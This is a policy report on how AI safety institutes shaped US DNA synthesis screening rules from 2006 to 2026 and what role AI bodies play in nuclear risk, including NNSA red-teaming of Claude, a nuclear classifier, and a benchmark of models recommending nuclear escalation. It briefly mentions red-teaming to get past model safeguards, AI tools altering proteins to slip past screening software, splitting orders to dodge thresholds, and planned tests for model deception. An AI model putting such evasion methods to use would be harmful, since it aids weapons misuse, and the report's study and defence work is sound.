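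Biology also suited the institutes because they could test a model's knowledge of it in the few weeks before the model's release. An evaluator can ask virologists to write hard questions about laboratory work, put the questions to the model and to other virologists, and compare the scores. The evaluator can keep the questions secret so that companies can't train a model on them. It is much harder to design a quick test of whether a model will damage elections or put people out of work. Governments also agreed already that biological weapons threatened national security, so the institutes did not have to argue the point.

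High scores do not prove that a beginner could make a virus. Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House, points out that being able to write a research protocol is different from being able to carry it out. He wrote in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that AI had not yet removed the need for synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Some evaluators therefore run slower and more expensive trials in which untrained people attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model's help and some with only the internet.

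Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It grew out of a government taskforce that had worked with Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy. In May 2024 the institute reported that several models answered more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. Its staff also try to get past the safeguards companies build into their models. In 2025 they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

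The US Commerce Department put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for skills in biology, hacking and software development. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biological risk therefore remained part of the institute's work even though the new administration ended much of the Biden administration's AI policy.

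The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice agree to assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The office has few weapons specialists of its own, and in 2025 it invited bids from outside organisations to help it assess these risks.

SecureBio, an American non-profit co-founded by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, is one of the few organisations that can write such tests. In April 2025 it and the Center for AI Safety released a set of practical virology questions on which the best model scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Such contracts and tests give governments better information about models, but they do not stop anyone from obtaining the materials for a pathogen. To restrict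 access to those materials, people worried about AI turned to a measure that biosecurity specialists had proposed long before.

### Screening before the AI institutes

Scientists can order DNA by entering its sequence on a supplier's website, and some laboratories make their own with benchtop synthesisers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is genuine. An AI model can provide only information, so anyone using one to make a new pathogen still has to turn a sequence into physical material, which a supplier can refuse to make.

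*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these policies back more than twenty years. In 2002, researchers in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from natural virus. In 2006, a Guardian reporter using an invented company name ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed requiring researchers with federal grants to buy from suppliers that met them.

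Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update than a law and needed no regulator to enforce it. The health department published it in 2010. In 2015 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, found that most suppliers were following it. But they too thought a funding condition would give companies a stronger incentive.

The health department began revising the guidance in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and issued a draft in April 2022. In its final notice, published in the Federal Register on 13 October 2023, the department attributed the revision to advances in molecular biology and the spread of benchtop machines. The new guidance shortened the sequence length that suppliers should check from 200 nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA) to 50. Compliance was still voluntary.

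### An AI order, a pathogen order and a new policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, seventeen days after that notice. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund biology to make compliance a condition of their grants. It also asked NIST to develop technical standards with industry, and asked the Department of Homeland Security to find ways to stress-test suppliers. The AI order thus made the advisory board's 2006 proposal federal policy. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), by the makers of a free screening tool, welcomed the order as a strong incentive for suppliers to screen.

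The science office published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, grant holders would have to buy from suppliers that declared themselves compliant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the plan for suppliers to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more at first, and of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before NIST had issued the standards or Homeland Security had produced the stress tests. The revocation was part of a broad rejection of Biden's AI policy and had little to do with DNA, but it left the framework's standing in doubt. Supporters of the funding condition had got it adopted after seventeen years by attaching it to AI, which also exposed it to a dispute about AI regulation.

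On 5 May 2025, nine days after the screening framework's starting date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Most of the order concerned federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and until November to plan how to extend screening to research without federal funding. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, told visitors to wait for the new version. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed screening that July, but officials missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who no longer knew which rules applied to them.

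The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026 as a presidential memorandum known as NSTM-6. It was 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | Legal force | Shortest sequence checked | Who checks the suppliers | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 nucleotides | Nobody | 8 years |
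| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 | Nobody | 3 years, 8 if possible |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Suppliers vouch for themselves | 3 years |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding | 50 | NIST | 8 years |

### How the 2026 policy works

The policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences, directly or through another grant holder. They may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027.

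To keep its certification, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has approved. If the software flags a sequence, the company that runs the software reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates and reports any concern it can't resolve. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

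The 50-nucleotide threshold is a compromise. Harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones, so a lower threshold produces more false alarms for expert staff to examine. Staff time has become a larger part of suppliers' costs as the price of DNA has fallen. When the health department asked for comments in 2020, most respondents who addressed the point favoured a threshold of 40 to 50 nucleotides. Esvelt thinks someone could still get around the threshold by splitting an order into shorter pieces among several suppliers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in the journal Science.

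NIST has to write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, approve the software, and test suppliers by placing realistic suspicious orders. It was already studying the security of synthetic DNA and building sets of test sequences for software developers, and Mehta and Hopkins call the early results encouraging. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding" and provides no money. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told Science that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time. Biden's 2023 order gave it similar tasks, which it had not finished when Trump revoked the order fifteen months later.

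A grant holder who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. False statements about compliance can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have good reason to stop staff from buying elsewhere. Esvelt expects this to give university biosafety officers a lot more work.

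The largest gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding can buy from suppliers that do not screen orders. These buyers carry out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. That fraction probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant and has good reason to avoid the paperwork. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those that sell only to buyers without federal funding save money by not screening.

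Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, identified further gaps. The rules cover only new benchtop machines, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back old ones. People can also alter an organism's DNA without ordering DNA.

The 2026 policy delays 50-nucleotide screening from October 2026, the date in the plan it replaced, to October 2027. In exchange, NIST will check whether suppliers and their software screen orders effectively, and earlier tests suggest that such checks are necessary. In a study reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers accepted disguised orders from Esvelt and two colleagues for DNA that a skilled person could have used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main consortium objected that the suppliers had followed the rules and knew the orders came from a respected laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.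 Both sides may be right, since a supplier can follow the rules and still miss a disguised order. In 2025 researchers from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins enough to escape some screening software. After they patched the software, it missed only about 3 per cent of the altered proteins.

### How much of this AI concern caused

Biosecurity specialists had worked out nearly all the content of the 2026 policy before AI institutes existed. The funding condition dates from 2006, the 50-nucleotide threshold from the 2020 comments and the 2022 draft, and the eight-year record-keeping from industry practice in 2009. Some legislators had also acted for reasons unrelated to chatbots. California passed a law in August 2022 requiring its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards. A stricter bill in Maryland failed in 2021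 after a technology trade group argued that the subject needed federal rules.

AI mainly affected timing and legal force. Without Biden's AI order, the 2023 guidance would have come out in the same month, but it would have been voluntary, like earlier guidance. Congress might eventually have added a funding condition, since members introduced bills on gene synthesis in July 2023. But one sponsor, Representative Anna Eshoo, had written to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, so concern about AI may also have influenced those bills.

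Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on synthesis screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Only four of the 18 have AI in their titles, although the 2024 framework also came from the AI order. Titles are a crude measure, and the count includes letters and press releases as well as orders. Mehta and Hopkins also attribute the increase to the COVID-19 pandemic, public warnings from American intelligence agencies about foreign germ weapons programmes, and the DNA industry's unusual support for binding rules. That support may be partly commercial, since, according to NTI's account of the 2026 policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip safeguards.

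The 2025 order came out of an older dispute about risky experiments. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. The government suspended funding for some such work from 2014 to 2017, and the argument over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory later revived the issue. AI still indirectly influenced the order's screening clause, because the framework that Trump told officials to replace would not have existed without Biden's AI order. The 2025 order also led to new rules on pathogen research in 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation found the rules' wording vague.

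Alarm about AI grew while the replacement screening policy was overdue. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By early October, Anthropic had disclosed five cases of people misusing its models for biological work and had banned their accounts. On 6 October, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies are to strengthen their own controls, including biosecurity controls. The screening policy followed a month later.

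This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that concern about AI got a stalled policy moving. A White House official said in August that the administration had been working on the subject for over a year. The June letter called for mandatory screening, but the policy made it mandatory only for federal grant holders, as the 2025 order had already required. If the letter had an effect, it probably influenced the policy's timing more than its scope.

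### The biosecurity offices that Washington closed and reopened

A shortage of staff may also explain the delay. At the end of Biden's term, about 30 White House staff worked on biosecurity, coordinating federal agencies and advising senior officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation of August 2026, reports that the new administration cut this team and that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit at the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

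These cuts came early in Trump's second term, as part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, and there is no sign that officials made them to free money for AI. They are therefore poor evidence that AI crowded out biosecurity.

White House biosecurity work revived in 2026 for two separate reasons. The White House reopened its pandemic office that spring in response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office had only two employees in July, down from 15 in 2024, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Fears about AI seem to be behind a second effort, a biosecurity initiative that Politico reported in August and that involved the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI and the White House had recently held several briefings on biological risk, with half a dozen agencies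 taking part.

Giving a cybersecurity office part of the work is asset reuse, and it looks like a substitute for the specialists who had left. Cybersecurity staff know how to deal with AI companies and test software, but few would know how to run a vaccine campaign or judge a report of an unfamiliar fever. Relying on briefings from OpenAI has another drawback because the company sells the models whose risks it is describing. A government with 30 specialists of its own would be better able to question those briefings.

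### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A future president could withdraw the 2026 policy as easily as Trump withdrew its predecessor, and only Congress can bind private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders and customers, and the Department of Commerce to list the dangerous sequences. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, it also provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers.

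Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, covers the same subject, and neither had become law by 12 November. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. Large DNA companies support a law covering the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which find compliance harder to afford.

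Britain issued guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every supplier in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's government has proposed mandatory screening in a gene technology bill, which had stalled by early 2026 over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

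American rules can reach some foreign suppliers because American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would adopt screening to keep their American customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive. More than 700 suppliers operate worldwide, and only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others may screen without advertising it.

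### Whether AI narrows biosecurity

Some specialists worry that fear of AI has reduced biosecurity to preventing misuse, mainly through DNA screening. Gronvall, who has supported screening since 2010 and testified for the Maryland bill, called screening necessary but only one of many measures when she discussed the 2026 policy. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

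After 2001, fear of attack led American health departments to assign nurses to smallpox vaccination, and the national stockpile bought anthrax vaccine while its stock of masks ran down. The AI institutes' methods could encourage a similar bias toward misuse. The institutes can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but these tests don't show whether a hospital has enough beds or a factory could make a new vaccine quickly. An official who relies on the institutes for advice will hear much more about misuse than about treatment.

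Defenders of the focus on synthesis reply that they chose it for its effectiveness. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, has evaluated more than 200 other physical points of control and still emphasises synthesis. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while honest scientists still get their DNA cheaply and easily (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). But the foundation compared synthesis with other ways of preventing misuse, so its choice doesn't settle how to divide spending between prevention and vaccines.

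Screening also costs the government very little. Suppliers and universities pay for most of it, and NIST has received no extra money for its part, so the 2026 policy almost certainly did not take funds from vaccines. The evidence so far suggests that the narrowing has affected officials' attention more than their budgets.

Some people alarmed by AI also work on other parts of biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on the convergence of AI and biology, has about 33 pages on prevention, including AI models and DNA screening, and nearly 90 on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and recovering. SecureBio, which writes virology tests for AI models, also looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and would find natural ones as readily as engineered ones. At the Pentagon, a former health official who led the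 rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines is working on AI tools for new defences against pandemics.

These examples rebut the criticism of experts better than the criticism of governments. A report can recommend any kind of measure, but the administration has so far adopted cheap ones, an unfunded screening rule and a voluntary accord with companies. Vaccine factories and hospital wards need appropriations every year, and it is unclear whether the officials who acted on AI would have paid for them if AI had never come up. The same administration had closed its pandemic office before alarm about AI grew, which suggests they would not have.

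How much the imbalance matters depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is. Epstein and colleagues describe a spectrum of opinion among specialists. At one end, sceptics regard screening as largely for show, because universities already supervise dangerous research and making a pathogen takes skills that no document can teach. At the other, specialists think AI is removing the skill barrier and that one capable attacker could cause a catastrophe. If the sceptics are right, the attention given to screening would do more good in hospitals. If the others are right, screening deserves its priority, but hospitals and vaccines would still have to deal with any attack that got past it.

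## AI governance bodies and nuclear risk, 2023–2026

The AI institutes have found much less to do about nuclear weapons than about biology. They mainly help assess whether an AI model could assist someone in building a bomb, and for that they rely on government weapons scientists. They have been largely absent from discussions among diplomats and heads of government about a second danger, the use of AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. No government has given an AI body a say over how many warheads countries keep or which treaties limit them.

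### Weapons scientists as AI testers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains American nuclear warheads and works to keep bomb material away from other countries and terrorists. Scientists at its laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, know which facts would help a bomb maker. Because those facts are secret, staff at AI companies mostly don't know them and can't judge whether a model's answer to a question about weapons is dangerous or merely wrong.

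In April 2024 NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous answers out of Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top-secret setting before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October President Biden gave the Energy Department 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, on both classified and unclassified systems. In November the U.S. AI Safety Institute started a task force to test models for national security risks, which the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories joined. More than ten agencies were participating by May 2026, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

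This is an unusual direction for asset reuse because it applies old nuclear expertise to a new hazard. The institute chairs the task force, but the NNSA leads the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. The institute therefore did not have to hire its own weapons physicists, who are scarce outside the laboratories. This arrangement may also explain why the institute's successor, CAISI, could leave nuclear weapons off its list of priorities.

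After a year of testing, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about power stations, medicine or policy. People without security clearances could use the list. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds. Because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, they tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

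These results are weaker evidence about false alarms than they seem. Anthropic put the classifier's overall accuracy at 96.2 per cent, which implies that about three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. In real use, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 came from a would-be bomb maker, even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

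When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The only correct flags Anthropic described were of its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic offered the method to other companies, but they do not have to use it.

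### What the work asks of the nuclear agency

Congress has tried to stop AI work from distracting the NNSA. Section 3117 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 lets the agency spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. The laboratories may still support AI programmes run by agencies outside the Energy Department, but those agencies must pay the full cost and the work must not interfere with nuclear security. Like the 2006 clauses that protect FEMA, Section 3117 is a legal barrier that keeps other work from crowding out the agency's main mission. Its payment rule makes it stricter about money than those clauses. But it doesn't increase the number of cleared physicists, and a laboratory still loses a scientist's time when another agency pays for it.

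Testing AI models for nuclear risk seems to fit within the NNSA's missions, and some new money has come with it. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million federal investment in the agency that began in December 2025. The money pays for computing to build and test AI models, for faster wildfire maps, and for moving a tool that assesses radiation emergencies from old desktop software to the cloud. The fund does not publish the split between the three. At least the last two would help the agency in a fire or a radiation accident even if AI never helped anyone build a bomb.

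NNSA probably gives more attention to its own use of AI than to safety testing. It asked companies how to build AI into its critical operations, with replies due in January 2026, and hoped for "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". In June NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its engineers had designed with AI and made partly by 3D printing, more quickly and cheaply than usual. Section 3117 does not limit such projects, because they serve the agency's nuclear missions. An AI expert at a weapons laboratory may therefore have to choose between testing outside models and building the laboratory's own.

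A House bill of July 2026, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act, would give the testing a firmer legal basis. It would direct the NNSA to run a seven-year evaluation programme and require developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years to give the testers secure access to their systems. The NNSA's work with Anthropic, by contrast, depends on the company's consent. The bill's two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, want a report to Congress within a year.

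The ATOMIC Act would also extend the NNSA's mandate beyond nuclear matters. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the tests would look for deception and unpredictable behaviour in high-stakes settings as well as sensitive nuclear information. Weapons scientists have no special skill at detecting deception in a language model, a task closer to the AI institutes' existing work. Like the bills on DNA screening, the act will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

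### Why the nuclear link is weaker than the biological one

Biological materials are easier to obtain than nuclear ones because germs multiply and suppliers sell custom DNA. Someone with a nuclear bomb design still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few companies or laboratories hold. Governments reserve their strictest protection for stocks of at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched form. Guards, barriers, cameras and separate computer networks protect these stocks, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others.

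The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, held workshops on AI and nuclear security in 2025 with a nuclear research centre in Vienna. The participating experts ranked the theft of bomb material and the sabotage of nuclear plants as the worst outcomes. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), access to the material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an attacker. AI might still help an attacker piece together a plant's layout from scattered public documents, plan a break-in or write convincing messages to trick staff.

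None of that help is specific to nuclear plants. The same skills would work against a chemical works or an electricity grid, so it is hard to write a test of nuclear knowledge that measures the danger. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the plants' defences may do more good than testing the models. Most of the work would then fall to nuclear regulators and the IAEA, which were working on nuclear security long before the AI institutes existed.

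Tests of models' hacking skills may therefore protect nuclear plants better than tests of what models know about bombs. American policy has moved toward hacking tests, though for other reasons. A White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up secret tests of models' cyber abilities that do not cover nuclear risk. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to need special handling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside check.

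AI companies have an interest in the Forum's conclusion, since it shifts the burden from their products to the people who guard nuclear material. The workshops also didn't cover weapons design, because discussing it would have required secret information, or the systems that control nuclear weapons. But the physical argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a terrorist with perfect instructions would still have no plutonium. A government that already has enrichment plants might gain more from AI advice than a terrorist would, but it also has its own engineers.

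The greatest nuclear danger comes from the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries already own. These countries' weapons laboratories can do their work without a chatbot, and their armed forces do not submit their software to AI institutes for approval. The institutes mostly test models that companies make for the public, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use.

### Who decides to launch

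Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the staff who assess the warning, and the links that carry a leader's order to the forces. Militaries could use AI to sort sensor data or suggest responses. This might help them detect a real attack sooner, but it might also make a false alarm convincing when officials have only minutes to question it.

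On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain had made a broader promise, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A president who personally orders a launch after reading a machine-written assessment would keep the American and Chinese promise, but would keep the French and British one only if people had supervised the machine closely enough.

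*Introducing NDM Bench*, published by Scale AI in December 2026, shows why the advice matters as well as the decision. Scale AI, which tests AI models and sells AI to the American military, worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They gave eight models 151 invented scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The models most inclined to escalate chose a nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time, and the least inclined about 8 per cent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions on average. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

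The researchers could not tell whether that last gap reflected bias or real differences between the two countries' situations. Multiple-choice answers to invented crises also do not predict what a military's own software would recommend. The instability is the more useful finding, because an officer who asks once would not know that a second try might produce a different recommendation. AI evaluators have methods for measuring this instability that nuclear diplomats lack on their own. An AI institute could run such tests on real command software, but only if the armed forces gave it access.

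The table shows the main international steps on military AI since the 2024 statement.

| Date | What governments did | Support |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23, on human control of NC3 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI in general, setting up talks in Geneva in 2026 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| November 2026 | Agreement in Geneva to keep negotiating on autonomous weapons | Passed after the US and Russia had weakened it |
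| December 2026 | Call by members of the nuclear ban treaty for human control of nuclear weapons | 75 member states, none with nuclear weapons |

None of these is binding. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control, but under the UN Charter it can only make recommendations to governments on such matters. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies stating that AI will not start a launch on its own, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. It provides for no inspections.

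All the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). Many of them had already promised roughly what it called for. According to Scale AI, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said in some form that humans will stay in control. They seem to object less to the principle than to being supervised by countries without nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also attributes the resolution's limits to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

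The nuclear ban treaty's members ended a week-long conference on 4 December 2026 by urging every nuclear-armed country to ensure human control of all weapons (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). The appeal keeps the subject in the news, but the treaty binds only governments without nuclear weapons. The autonomous weapons talks involve the big military powers, but they left open whether any future rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

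The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a voluntary text with a line on human control of nuclear weapons. China took part but did not endorse it. The organisers later postponed the third summit, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

### Whether AI talks opened a channel

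The best evidence that AI governance bodies were reused for nuclear risk is the order of events between the United States and China in 2023 and 2024. The two countries held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, their first in several years, and met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. China suspended the nuclear talks that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, while China was still refusing to hold nuclear talks, Biden and Xi issued a statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

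China could agree with the United States on human control over the use of nuclear weapons more easily than on arms limits. It has long refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A promise of human control sets no numbers, doesn't require China to disclose anything about its forces, and probably forbids nothing that either government was planning. It may still discourage later officials from proposing an automated launch system, and either government could quote it if the other appeared to be building one.

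The channel was still weak, because the two leaders' summit statement included no schedule of meetings, exchange of information or means of verification. China then declined to support resolution 80/23, which would have put a similar principle into a UN text. In 2025 the United States voted against both that resolution and a more general one, which it had supported in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that US delegates said the general resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control of a critical technology.

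That objection concerns AI governance, and because of it the United States did not support a text on military risks. The UN's civilian track avoids the problem by not covering weapons. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Its sponsors had left out military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

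### Arsenals and treaties

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021.

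AI governance had no part in that outcome. The main obstacles to a replacement are the war, Russian objections to American missile defence, Russia's stock of shorter-range weapons and American insistence that China join. An AI institute has no expertise that would resolve any of these, and its parent ministry usually deals with commerce, technology or science, not defence.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a clearer connection, though still a thin one. In resolution 80/23 the General Assembly asked meetings of the parties to relevant treaties to take up human control of nuclear command. Doing so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would reuse an old forum for a new risk. Its members include five nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. But its review conferences decide by consensus, so any one of the five can block a text that it would not vote for in the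 General Assembly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The case for linking AI and nuclear talks

AI could make nuclear agreements easier to verify. The UN General Assembly has asked governments to explore using it to verify disarmament, and the US Energy Department already uses it to search sensor data for signs of secret weapons work. Inspectors could also use it to search more satellite images than people have time to study. This is more an argument for using AI than for governing it, but AI governance bodies could help when a finding is disputed. A government accused of cheating will ask how often the program is wrong, and an institute that tests AI models could answer more credibly than the accuser's intelligence service.

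Others expect AI inspections to revive the habit of letting foreigners inspect sensitive sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would grow out of the network of AI institutes, monitor safety rules and eventually inspect data centres. His concern is AI rather than warheads, but if rival governments got used to such visits, some of the techniques and trust might carry over to nuclear sites. He expects the agency to take years or decades to set up, so it could not help replace New START soon.

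The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a programme that teaches mid-career national security staff about AI. After the first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Murphy (2026), in *Two Black Boxes*, argued that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields. The institute is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis. Leaders could use such a system to ask about a suspicious AI warning as well as a missile launch. Of all the ideas for linking AI and nuclear risk, this one needs the least agreement, because rivals can install the system without first settling what they will say on it.

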